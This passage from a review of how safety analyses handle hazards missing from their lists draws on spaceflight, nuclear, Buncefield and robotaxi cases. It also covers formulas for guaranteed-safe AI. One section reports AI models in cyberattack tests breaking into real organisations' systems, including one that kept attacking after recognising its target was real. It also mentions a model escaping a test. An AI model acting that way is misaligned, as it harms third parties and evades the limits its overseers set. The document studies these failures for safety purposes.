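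### From a familiar car to an unfamiliar system

The fault-tree results can be translated into errors in the reserve. Engineers who have calculated the risk from listed conditions, *a*, still need to add something for the rest. If they think that unlisted conditions will cause a fraction *q* of all injuries, their reserve is approximately

*a* × *q* / (1 − *q*).

The students' answer, a *q* of 14.0%, gives a reserve of 0.16*a*. With *q* at 46.8%, the reserve is 0.88*a*, more than five times as large. The mechanics' answer gives a reserve about a third as large as it should be.

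The factors of three and five depend on how much the psychologists deleted, so it would be a mistake to apply them to every intuitive reserve. If they had removed only mischief, "all other problems" would have needed just 12.9%, and even students who forgot mischief completely would have given that category about 8%. In the worked example for the shuttle, by contrast, unlisted conditions cause 99.9% of injuries and the reserve is 1,000 times *a*. An engineer who estimated *q* at 14% would need to multiply her reserve by about 6,000.

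The deleted branches were also familiar. A student who left out ignition faults would presumably have agreed, if asked, that they can stop a car. For the participants, these faults were unlisted but not unconceived. Experimenters can delete only what they already know about, so this design cannot measure how well people allow for conditions that nobody has thought of.

People may allow even less well for conditions they have never conceived of, because they cannot recall them, however long they think. But they may also be more cautious about an unfamiliar system. Someone who has never seen a driverless shuttle knows that her experience is limited, whereas most drivers think they know why cars fail to start. Experiments with a familiar car cannot show which effect is stronger.

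Researchers could test how well engineers judge what a hazard list leaves out by using old lists for systems that were new then and have since been used for many years. They would ask engineers who do not know the later history to estimate how much harm came from conditions missing from each list, then compare their estimates with the accident records. Those records would still omit any condition that had not yet caused an accident, or that investigators had failed to recognise.

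## Accident records and case reports of unlisted conditions

Accident records let researchers compare the risk that analysts calculated from a list with the losses that followed. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2015) made this comparison for spacecraft and nuclear reactors in NASA-funded work.

Benjamin and colleagues examined *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which analysts list the scenarios that could cause a loss, estimate the probability of each and add up the results. The total will be too low if the analysts miss a scenario or underestimate the probability of one they listed. Benjamin and colleagues combine the two errors into one quantity, "unknown or underappreciated" risk. They note that space programmes routinely hold reserves for cost and mass but not for the probability of an accident.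 According to figures they took from Wikipedia, the Hubble Space Telescope cost 3.3 times its original estimate after inflation, and the Space Shuttle programme 4.6 times. They suspect that risk estimates are too optimistic for similar reasons.

### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

NASA lost two Space Shuttles with their crews. Challenger broke up in 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, after hot gas leaked past a seal in a booster rocket. Columbia broke up in 2003 on its way back to Earth, because insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and punctured a wing.

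Two losses are too few to show how the risk changed from flight to flight, so Benjamin and colleagues relied on a model. After the Columbia accident, analysts had built a full risk assessment that took account of both losses. They had then used it to estimate the risk at each earlier launch, given the design at the time. For the first flight, they estimated a one in 12 chance of losing the crew.

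Benjamin and colleagues next estimated what a detailed assessment would have found if neither accident had happened. For the two scenarios behind the accidents, debris strikes and solid rocket motor failure, they used the much lower probabilities from later assessments. The risk with hindsight was about 5 times the risk without it just before Challenger's last flight, and about 3 times the risk without it before the 87th flight.

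They call the higher figure the actual risk, but it also comes from a model, and the flight record does little to confirm it. If the risk had been one in 12 on each of the first 25 flights, NASA would have expected about two losses, and it had one. If the risk had been one in 60, a fifth as high, the chance of at least one loss would still have been about one in three.

The factor of 5 also understates the error in most of the predictions people actually made, because it describes a thorough assessment that nobody carried out at the time. In 1982, one firm used engineering judgement to put the risk between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, roughly 80 to 800 times lower than one in 12. The following year, a second firm relied more on data and estimated about one in 35. Later, more formal assessments were not always closer. Two from the 1990s gave one in 131 and one in 234.

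In the model, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, but a change some years later raised it by about 80%. NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a government directive, and more debris then struck the Shuttle, which nobody had expected. The change was made for a reason unrelated to flight safety, but it made a roughly correct risk assessment wrong.

### Rockets and reactors

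Rocket launches provide many more failures to count. Benjamin and colleagues list 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1999. Fifteen of them made at least five launches. Across the first five launches of each, 21 of 75 failed (28%). Over all 3,665 launches, the failure rate was about 7%.

Some of this drop arises because systems with more launches count for more in the average. Two closely related Soviet rockets, Soyuz and Molniya, accounted for 43% of all launches, while two of the least reliable systems flew only 17 times between them. If each of the 15 systems counts equally, the long-run failure rate is about 12%, and the early rate is a little over twice as high.

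Early failures also include risks that engineers knew about and accepted. Most programmes made no risk assessment at the time, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer from the failure records how much of the early risk was known. They acknowledge that other methods give significantly different early failure rates from the same data. On their estimates, the total early risk was about 10 times the known risk for Soyuz and Molniya, which Soviet engineers developed under extreme time pressure. It was about 3 times the known risk for the American Atlas rocket. For Delta, the two were roughly equal. Delta was based on an older rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its ten launches in its first year. Delta's designers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

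The total risk of each system fell in proportion to e^(−0.018*n*) after *n* flights. It halved about every 40 flights, and about a tenth of the original risk was left after 125. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the similar rates to a policy shared by all the programmes of removing the cause of each failure as soon as it appeared.

That explanation limits how far other engineers can apply the figure of 40. Rocket engineers learned from failures, and Atlas failed ten times in its first 19 flights. The fleet of driverless campus shuttles makes 40 trips in under an hour, but at the illustrative rate of one injury every sixteen months, ten injuries would take more than 13 years. Its engineers would have to learn mainly from near misses, and some dangerous conditions don't cause near misses.

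For nuclear power, Benjamin and colleagues could test a prediction. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full modern assessment of its kind, estimated that the core of an American commercial reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, reactors around the world had run for a total of 15,080 years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one every 5,000 years, or four times the predicted rate.

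Three accidents support only a rough estimate. If the prediction had been right, about 0.75 accidents would have been expected, and the probability of three or more would have been about 4%. So the prediction was probably too low, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from slightly below the prediction to almost 12 times it. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident because it had a single cause, although by their own account it involved three separate melts. Counting all three would raise the ratio of observed to expected accidents from 4 to between 6 and 7. On the other hand, the prediction was for American reactors, and only Three Mile Island was American.

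They add that the first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, which implies 10 times the predicted rate, and conclude that the total risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the calculated risk. The upper figure is less reliable, because a period chosen to end soon after an accident always makes accidents look frequent. Miller (2022), in *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer*, cites a 2011 estimate of one core accident in 6,667 years, which would be 3 times the predicted rate.

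### A table of suggested margins

Benjamin and colleagues used these records to draw up guidelines for how much extra risk an assessment of a new system should allow for. They express this margin as a multiple of the known risk. If the total risk is 5 times the known risk, the margin is 4 times the known risk.

| Margin, as a multiple of the known risk | Where it applies | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
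| 0 | The same or an equivalent system has completed at least 125 uses, and its risk has levelled off | Four launch programmes after 125 flights |
| About 1 | A new system with little time pressure and no significantly new technology, whose managers put safety first and listen to staff | Delta |
| About 2 | New technology with moderate time pressure and cost at least as important as safety, or with significant time pressure but safety first | Atlas, and the Space Shuttle as it might have been with later improvements |
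| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, and a hierarchical management | The Space Shuttle, with some support from reactors |
| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, and safety well behind cost or schedule | Soyuz and Molniya |

They describe a margin of 4 as typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience. They also say that the guidelines are not binding, that most of the data come from spaceflight, and that the multiples do not apply to an assessment that knowingly leaves out important sources of risk. They seem to have added some caution in the second row, since they found almost no excess risk in Delta's early flights.

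Older data on other equipment give similar multiples. Early failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rate for some hydro-mechanical devices and up to 6 times for American army systems such as helicopters and radar. Benjamin and colleagues halve these ratios, to 6 and 3, to allow for improvements in technology. This is an assumption based on how far known risks fell for the Space Shuttle.

A margin of 4 means that unknown and underappreciated risks cause 80% of losses. The mechanics who saw a pruned fault tree attributed only 21.5% of failures to unnamed causes. The two figures describe very different systems, but an engineer who judged a new rocket's unlisted risks as the mechanics did would set far too small a margin.

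Benjamin and colleagues use a multiple because a measure against one danger often protects against others. For example, after the loss of Columbia, NASA had the Shuttle's surface photographed in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the photographs could also reveal damage from micrometeoroids. Benjamin and colleagues concede that this does not hold when engineers address a known risk very narrowly, which is one reason to doubt that the multiple suits a guarantee based on proof.

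### What the ratios measure

Benjamin and colleagues attribute both Space Shuttle losses to underappreciated risks rather than unknown ones. Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that the seals could fail at low temperatures, and before the Columbia accident that foam from the tank could damage the Shuttle. Past successes had made the engineers overconfident, and nobody had properly tested the model of foam damage across the full range of flight conditions. Benjamin and colleagues think unknown risks were rare because much of the technology was mature and NASA had tested the new parts extensively before the first crewed flight.

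So the factor of 5 is weak evidence about the unlisted-condition rate. Both dangers came from scenarios that an analyst could have listed, and the error was in the probability. In the campus shuttle's formula, this is a mistake in *a*, the risk under listed conditions, and it would remain if *c* were zero. A regulator who needs only the total may not care which term is wrong. But if she adds a fivefold margin to a separate reserve for unconceived conditions, that margin will mostly cover errors in *a*.

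The reactor accidents are closer to omissions. At Three Mile Island, the operators lacked adequate instruments for diagnosing the problem, a factor the 1975 study had not included. At Chernobyl, staff took harmful actions of a type that risk analyses did not cover at the time. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk, which gives one accident from known risks in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. They admit in a footnote that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk, and that a single accident cannot show whether the estimate was wrong or the operators were unlucky. If Fukushima is reclassified as underappreciated, no core has melted from a known risk, and the record no longer closely matches the prediction.

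Columbia is open to a similar dispute. Miller, a retired safety engineer, lists 30 well-known accidents and considers Columbia the only one that was entirely random. He argues that the other 29 depended on things that people knew or could have known. The loss of Columbia may have involved both chance and a flawed assessment, since foam can strike a wing by chance and engineers can still have underestimated how often it would. But someone who attributes the loss to chance alone will not count it as evidence of a flawed assessment, which leaves only half of the Shuttle evidence.

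Miller's larger complaint is that numerical risk assessments are too inaccurate to be useful. He cites two European studies which found that the results of such assessments could not be trusted to within a factor of 10,000. A margin of 4 would offer little protection against errors that large. However, those studies concerned industrial plants, and the 1975 reactor prediction was wrong by far less.

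He came to this view after an explosion at a plant where he was responsible for safety. Flammable liquid had leaked from a faulty vessel into the water system, and a heater ignited the vapour in a building meant to hold only treated water. In the risk model, the dangerous area covered the parts of the site with the most equipment and left out the water building. The engineers would not have known to look there however much they had scaled up the calculated risk.

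### Buncefield and "atypical" accidents

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began to fill a tank with petrol at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. According to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, the tank's level gauge stopped moving at about 3 a.m., although petrol was still flowing in. The tank was full by about 5.20, and the system that should have cut off the supply did not operate. Petrol poured down the outside of the tank and formed a cloud of vapour about two metres deep, which spread beyond the depot. At 6.01 the cloud exploded, and the fire engulfed more than 20 large tanks. The damage cost about £1 billion. Nobody died, but it was early on a Sunday, when the nearby offices were almost empty.

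The depot's safety report had treated a large pool of burning fuel as the worst credible accident. Paltrinieri, who analysed the case in a doctoral thesis, reports that the assessment at first considered a vapour cloud explosion, but only one that began while a road tanker was loading. Neither the industry nor the authorities thought it realistic that an overfilled tank would cause one.

Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Accident Scenarios*, call such an event *atypical*, meaning that it departs from what analysts normally expect, so standard methods regularly miss it or analysts leave it out without properly assessing the risk. They divide these scenarios into "unknown knowns", which have happened before or appear in some record the analysts did not use, and "unknown unknowns", for which no record exists. Their other main example is the 2001 explosion of stored ammonium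 nitrate in Toulouse, which killed 30 people. The site's safety report covered a fire in the store but not an explosion, although ammonium nitrate had exploded many times in the previous century.

The Buncefield explosion was largely an unknown known, a hazard that was on record but that experts had overlooked. Vapour cloud explosions had occurred at oil depots about once every five years since the mid-1960s, and by one estimate a tank was overfilled once in every 3,300 filling operations. In the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report*, the Board's chairman recalls that the Board at first accepted the common view among British experts that the event was unprecedented. It then learned of other large explosions of petrol vapour in the open, which nobody seemed to have investigated thoroughly.

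The violence of the explosion is harder to classify. Experts knew that burning vapour can build up high pressure inside a building or among dense pipework, but most of the Buncefield cloud was in the open, with little pipework around it. In 2007 an expert group still could not find one explanation that fitted all the evidence. One possibility was that trees and undergrowth along a lane had sped up the flame. An analyst in 2004 who had read about every earlier accident might therefore have listed an explosion but expected a much weaker one.

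Later research added a condition that few people would have listed. The *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, found that a high proportion of large vapour cloud explosions happen in almost no wind. Researchers had to compare many accidents to discover this, and the staff of a single depot could not have done so from their own experience.

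Even after a famous accident, some safety lists still omit its cause. In October 2009, vapour clouds exploded at depots in Puerto Rico and in Jaipur, India, within six days of each other. The Jaipur explosion killed 11 people.

Paltrinieri tested whether a better technique would have helped by applying an advanced European method of hazard identification to Buncefield and Toulouse. It identified neither accident. He then developed a procedure that adds a systematic search of past accidents, near misses and technical studies. This let him include the cascade of droplets that made the petrol evaporate so fast at Buncefield. But he already knew about the cascade, so this is weak evidence that the procedure would have found it in 2004. He accepts that no such search can identify an event that has left no trace in any record.

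### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, and that driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

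Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally ask for confirmation that their choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested, which made the congestion worse. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

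The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. But such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose the people who answer requests can handle ten a minute. If five arrive each minute, hardly any car has to wait. If 15 arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute, reaching 300 after an hour. A car that joins it then will wait half an hour.

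"Dark traffic signal" was thus on Waymo's list, and the cars generally handled it. The plan did not account for how many cars would need help at the same moment. An operational design domain describes the surroundings of one vehicle, so it would not normally include this number. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out in a commentary that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam might have meant moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

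The case also shows why a completeness claim has to specify a harm. Waymo's plan for dark signals may have been nearly complete for collisions at junctions, but it was incomplete for blocked streets, which can delay an ambulance even when there has been no collision.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, who compiled the long list of road hazards with Fratrik, as saying that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power, damage roads and fill the streets with people all at once. Earthquakes are a familiar hazard in San Francisco, but it is an open question whether anyone has worked out how thousands of simultaneous problems would affect the fleet.

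### AI tests with an open connection

The AI developer Anthropic tests whether its Claude models could carry out cyberattacks. In one common exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers run the models without some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models can do. The exercise is therefore safe only if the model cannot reach real computers.

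Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how this condition failed. The models were told that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside firm that ran some of the tests, and neither company knew. In six test runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, mostly by exploiting basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

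The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real, yet continued the attack. Another noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation after all. The newest stopped once it identified its target as real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated incidents.

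The instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, so someone had already thought of this condition. The safety of the test depended on there being no access, but nobody had verified that. Anthropic says that checking every possible connection before the tests and monitoring them in real time would have exposed the problem sooner.

The second gap was that the instructions set no limits on where the model could search, because limits seemed unnecessary in a sealed environment. When the seal failed, the model had been told to attack and had also been told that everything it could reach was simulated. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, though this is the company's assessment of its own work.

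Closing the connection would not have removed every danger of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a follow-up from 31 August, mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported earlier that month. One of the same models took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it access. The follow-up also says that Anthropic was planning an independent review of its own incidents.

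### Why the conditions were missing

Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing unknown risk*, a review of research on the chemical industry, describe several reasons why accidents depart from the scenarios that companies foresee. Companies do poor safety studies, dismiss a scenario as too unlikely, do not fully understand a danger, regard some accidents as unforeseeable, or fail to notice that a risk has changed over time. All but one of these reasons can apply when somebody has already thought of the danger, and the cases above fit that pattern:

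| Case | What the analysis lacked | Had anyone conceived of it? | Why it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger and Columbia | A realistic probability for a known danger | Yes, NASA's engineers | Overconfidence and weak testing |
| Buncefield: the explosion | A vapour cloud from an overfilled tank | Yes, specialists who knew of earlier accidents | The depot's analysts considered such explosions only during tanker loading |
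| Buncefield: its violence | Very high pressure in an open cloud | Unclear | Nobody understood the mechanism |
| San Francisco | Thousands of dark signals at once | Yes, on a smaller scale | The plan dated from a smaller fleet |
| AI tests | A connection to the internet | Yes, Anthropic | Nobody checked that it was closed |

Only the violence of the Buncefield explosion is a plausible example of an unconceived condition. If these cases are representative, analysts could prevent many accidents without having to imagine anything new, by searching old records, testing their premises and revising their plans as a system grows. Lindhout and colleagues similarly argue that chemical companies nearly always face partly known risks and neglect the known part.

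We should not infer that unconceived conditions are rare, for two reasons. First, accidents easily seem predictable in hindsight, as Paltrinieri notes, and investigators with a particular accident in mind can search the past for anything like it. Second, whether a condition counts as already conceived depends on how broadly they describe it. In 2005 everyone knew of "an explosion at an oil depot", but perhaps no one had thought of "a violent explosion of petrol vapour in the open, on a still night, after a tank overflows". Stanford's historical cases avoid some of this difficulty, because a theory has a definite content that a scientist either did or did not formulate.

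Accident records also contain only the harm that somebody noticed. The earliest of the AI incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic could contact had detected nothing. Anthropic found the incidents in July, when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. They occurred in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, but before the search the company's records would have shown none.

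## How safety standards and guarantees allow for unlisted conditions

Engineers in several industries have written rules for working with a list of safety conditions that may be incomplete. Some rules call for a probability, while others call for a safety margin, monitoring once the system is in use, or only a written statement that something may be missing. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI use a similar mix.

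### An entry for everything else

*On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes a risk analysis as a table in which each row gives a scenario, its probability and the damage it would cause. One objection to such analyses was that nobody could ever finish the table. Kaplan and Garrick answered it by adding a last row for all scenarios not otherwise included. This makes the table complete by definition, and the analysts have to decide how much probability to assign to that row.

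They proposed using Bayes' theorem for this, taking as evidence that no "other" scenario has occurred so far. Their approach requires a number, which depends on the choice of prior. After 1,000 trips without a surprise, for example, Laplace's prior gives a chance of one in 1,000 that the next trip will bring one, while Haldane's gives one in a million. The last row also needs a figure for damage, which is hard to supply for a scenario that nobody can describe.

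### Known and unknown gaps in nuclear risk assessments

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets nuclear plant operators use probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) to support requests such as a change to a plant's operating rules. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how to deal with what such an assessment leaves out. In August 2026, the NRC's index page for the guidance still listed the 2017 revision as the latest.

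Drouin and colleagues separate known gaps from unknown ones. A plant's analysts may know, for instance, that they have no model of earthquakes, or that their model covers the reactor at full power but not during a shutdown. Other gaps are unknown because nobody has recognised that a phenomenon is possible.

An operator whose model has a known gap can extend the model, change the request so that the gap no longer matters, or show that the missing risk is too small to affect the decision. Showing that the risk is small sometimes takes no calculation. For example, an avalanche cannot hit a plant in the middle of a desert. Otherwise, analysts can do a *bounding analysis*, which assumes the worst credible outcome and an upper limit on how often it happens. For fires in one room, they might assume that every fire destroys all the equipment in the room and that the fire suppression system never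 works. A less extreme analysis might use a high estimate for the chance that an operator makes a mistake, instead of setting it to 1 as a bounding analysis would.

Analysts may also drop a hazard if it occurs at least 100 times less often than another hazard and would do no more damage. But fifty such hazards could add up to half the risk of the hazard they were compared with, so Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to consider the combined risk of everything they drop.

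A bounding analysis is limited by what its analysts consider credible. Drouin and colleagues define a credible outcome as one that relevant experts can believe and that has a sound technical basis. The experts who thought an explosion like the one at Buncefield was unrealistic could have left it out of a bounding analysis too.

Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can bound a gap without knowing that it exists, and they leave unknown gaps to other methods, such as safety margins. They also recommend a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action. A margin can protect against an unconceived condition if the condition affects something that the engineers did consider. For example, a wall built for twice the expected height of flood water can hold back a flood with an unforeseen cause, but it will not protect the plant from a fire.

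### Unknown scenarios on the road

ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that road vehicles cause when nothing in them has broken but their design cannot cope with a situation. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. For the campus shuttle, smoke is at first an unknown hazardous scenario. It becomes a known hazardous one when a tester discovers it, and stops being hazardous if the engineers make the shuttle respond safely.

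The maker has to show that the risk remaining from known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. To do this, it chooses a criterion for acceptable risk and a validation target, such as a distance that test vehicles must cover without a certain kind of hazardous behaviour. The standard requires a number, but the maker has to choose and justify it. If the target is a distance without any such behaviour, the rule of three limits what meeting the target can show. The maker also has to monitor the vehicles after release.

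UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Philip Koopman led the drafting, and the standard contains long lists of prompts similar to those he compiled with Fratrik. The maker has to address the relevant prompts but does not have to meet a fixed level of risk. The maker also has to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can reveal that part of the safety case is wrong. If the shuttle's safety case assumes that the camera detects people at 30 metres, an indicator might count how often it detects someone only at a shorter distance, and smoke could raise that count before anyone had thought of smoke as a possible condition.

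In *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017) observe that existing hazard analysis techniques tend to ignore what analysts do not know they do not know. They drew up their own checklist from research on more than 30 topics and grouped its entries under people, organisations, technology, processes, information and environment. They do not claim it is complete, and they warn against relying on it too much.

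A checklist can still help with conditions that somebody has half noticed. Leong and colleagues imagine a meeting before a test flight, in which a junior engineer wonders whether the pilot's many tasks might be distracting but stays silent because he is not sure that this matters. "Distraction" is one of the entries on their checklist, and reading it out might have prompted him to speak. The team would then have known that it needed to find out how dangerous the distraction was.

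### Doubts that remain in a safety case

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases. Its users look for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong, and try to answer each one. If they cannot fully answer a defeater, they record it as a *residual doubt*, which they may accept if they judge the risk from it to be small enough.

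Bloomfield and Rushby want the justification to be so thorough that no credible new information would change the conclusion. This is also a kind of completeness claim, but about objections instead of road conditions. The shuttle's engineers could record "there may be conditions we have not listed" as a residual doubt. To judge how serious that doubt was, they would need some idea of how often such conditions occur and how dangerous they are.

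| Source | Number for unlisted conditions | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Garrick | A probability for the "other" row | None |
| Drouin and colleagues | A bound, but only for gaps that somebody has identified | Margins, monitoring and corrective action |
| ISO 21448 | A validation target that the maker chooses | Monitoring after release |
| UL 4600 | No fixed level of risk | Answers to prompts, and indicators measured in use |
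| Assurance 2.0 | Optional | A record of each remaining doubt and a judgement of its risk |

### From confidence in a claim to a probability of failure

An engineer may be able to say how confident she is in a claim without knowing what would happen if it were false. In 2011, Peter Bishop and colleagues worked out what such a statement supports. Suppose that she has confidence 1 − *x* that the probability of failure on a single use is at most *p*. The remaining *x* is her doubt. In the worst case, the system is certain to fail if the claim is false, and fails with probability *p* if it is true. Her probability of failure is then at most

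*x* + (1 − *x*)*p* = *x* + *p* − *xp*.

If she is 99.9% confident in the shuttle's proved figure of one in a billion, *x* is 0.001, and the formula gives just over one in 1,000. Nearly all of that result comes from her doubt, so the proved figure hardly affects it. To support one in a million in this way, she would need to be at least 99.9999% confident in the proof and everything it assumes.

It can therefore be better to make a weaker claim with more confidence. If we are 99% confident that the probability of failure is at most one in a billion, we can support an overall figure of only about one in 100. If we are 99.9% confident that it is at most one in 10,000, we can support about one in 900.

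The formula has the same form as the two-part formula for the shuttle, with the danger of an unlisted condition set to its maximum. But *x* covers mistakes in the proof as well as omissions from the list, and it is a credence, like the chance of a flawed argument that Ord and colleagues discuss.

Experience quickly rules out the worst case. If the shuttle were certain to injure someone whenever the claim was false, the first safe trip would prove the claim true. Suppose that the probability of injury is the same on every trip, that trips are independent, and that 1,000 trips have passed safely. The most damaging possibility is then a system with a failure probability of about one in 1,000, which has a 37% chance of surviving that long. The probability of an injury on the next trip is at most about

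0.001 × 0.001 × 0.37,

or one in 2.7 million. The engineer gets this low figure only because she began with a doubt of 0.001. If she had begun with a doubt of one half, the same 1,000 trips would support little better than one in 3,600.

### Treating the modelled risk as evidence

Two of the three authors of the NASA margins later proposed a way to include unknown causes in the risk assessment itself. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, add an extra branch for "unknown failure causes" at each level of a fault tree where analysts have some opinion about the total risk. The system fails if either a known or an unknown cause occurs. If the two are independent,

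*P*ₜ = *P*ₖ + *P*ᵤ − *P*ₖ*P*ᵤ,

where *P*ₖ is the probability of failure from known causes, *P*ᵤ is the probability from unknown ones and *P*ₜ is the total. Rearranging this gives

*P*ᵤ = (*P*ₜ − *P*ₖ) / (1 − *P*ₖ).

Nobody can calculate *P*ᵤ from its parts, because the parts are unknown. Analysts have to start with a belief about the total probability of failure and infer *P*ᵤ from it. Everett and Dezfuli think analysts can usually do this, since most new systems resemble older ones. Launch vehicles, for example, have levelled off at around one failure in 200 launches, so it would be reasonable to doubt that a new one will fail less than once in 500. Someone with no belief about the total, they argue, would have no reason to suspect that unknown causes exist.

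In Everett and Dezfuli's worked example, the average probability is 0.1 for known causes and 0.3 for the total, so the formula gives about 0.22 for unknown causes. They also allow for uncertainty in both figures. They assume the uncertainties are correlated, as they might be if the quality of the safety programme affected both kinds of risk, and their simulation gives an average of 0.23 for unknown causes.

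The analysts' belief about the total should also change when they see the result of the risk assessment. To allow for this, Everett and Dezfuli introduce a *completeness factor*, the fraction of the total risk that the analysis has captured:

*C* = *P*ₖ / *P*ₜ.

The completeness factor is uncertain too. In the example its average is 0.3, which agrees with the prior belief about the total risk, and the updated total stays at about three times the modelled risk. The calculation treats the risk model's output as 100 separate samples. This almost eliminates the model's own uncertainty, so the answer depends mainly on the prior belief about the total risk and on the completeness factor.

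The shuttle is an example of those two beliefs conflicting. Suppose that experience with similar vehicles suggests a total risk of about one in a million, and the engineers are about two-thirds sure that this is right to within a factor of ten. Their analysis then gives a risk of one in a billion, but they expect such an analysis to capture only about a third of the total. If they are two-thirds sure that this share is right to within a factor of three, and the uncertainties follow a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, the updated total risk is about one in 100 million. If they are two-thirds sure of the share only to within a factor of 100, the updated total is about one in 3 million.

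The same proof and the same experience thus give totals that differ by a factor of about 30, depending on how well the engineers think they know how complete their analysis is. Rocket engineers could check that belief against old analyses and later failures, but there may be hardly any such records for driverless shuttles.

The method has practical advantages over a standard risk assessment. A long run of successful flights lowers the probability of a common unknown cause, but would barely change an assessment that contained only known causes. The extra branches can also show that most of the unknown risk probably lies in one part of the system, such as a new engine, even if most of the known risk lies elsewhere. Engineers can then test that part more.

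### Errors in the world model of a guaranteed-safe AI

Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI also include a correction for mistakes in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an AI system with a proof that it will meet its safety specification for *n* steps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they say, we should believe that the system will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

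(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million, the formula gives 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps. A controller that makes ten decisions a second reaches a million steps in about 28 hours. To keep the figure at 99% over a million steps, ε would have to be about one in 100 million.

The formula requires ε to limit the chance of an error at the next step, whatever has happened so far. An average error rate is not enough. Suppose every run of a million steps contains exactly one error, at a random point. The average rate is one in a million, and using that as ε gives a 37% chance of an error-free run, but the true chance is zero.

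The formula is pessimistic in another way, since it counts every error in the world model as a violation of the specification. If an error led to a violation only one time in 100, the chance of getting through a million steps safely would be at least 99%. But using this figure requires knowing how dangerous the errors are, which is the quantity engineers find hardest to estimate for unlisted conditions.

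Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest letting a system operate only for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. Shorter periods make verification easier and let each proof guarantee a higher probability of safety. They do not by themselves raise that probability for the system's whole life, since a million one-step guarantees combine to give the same 37%. The extra safety comes from what people learn between periods. If they discover smoke on Tuesday, they can include it in Wednesday's world model.

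### Sets of models

In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model can return a set of probability distributions, rather than a single one, for each state of the world and action of the AI system. The verifier can then require the system to be safe under every distribution in the set.

For example, the shuttle's engineers might not know how often pedestrians step off the kerb. They could include every rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 and prove that the risk is acceptable at all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour similarly, by allowing each person a range of possible behaviours without saying how likely each one is.

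A wide set of distributions protects against a wrong probability. Like the rule to stop in poor visibility, it can also cover smoke that nobody has thought of, if it includes the smoke's effect on the camera. But the engineers have to decide how wide to make the set. If it is too narrow, it may leave out the true distribution, and if it is too wide, the proof will fail because the shuttle is dangerous under some distribution in the set.

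### Why the true theory has to be on the list

Another approach uses evidence to select which theories a system should take seriously. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a safety check that keeps many theories of the world and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. Before the AI system acts, the check uses the theories that remain plausible to estimate how much harm the action could do, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

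Suppose that *T* is the true theory, *w* is its prior and *D* is all the data so far. Bayes' rule gives

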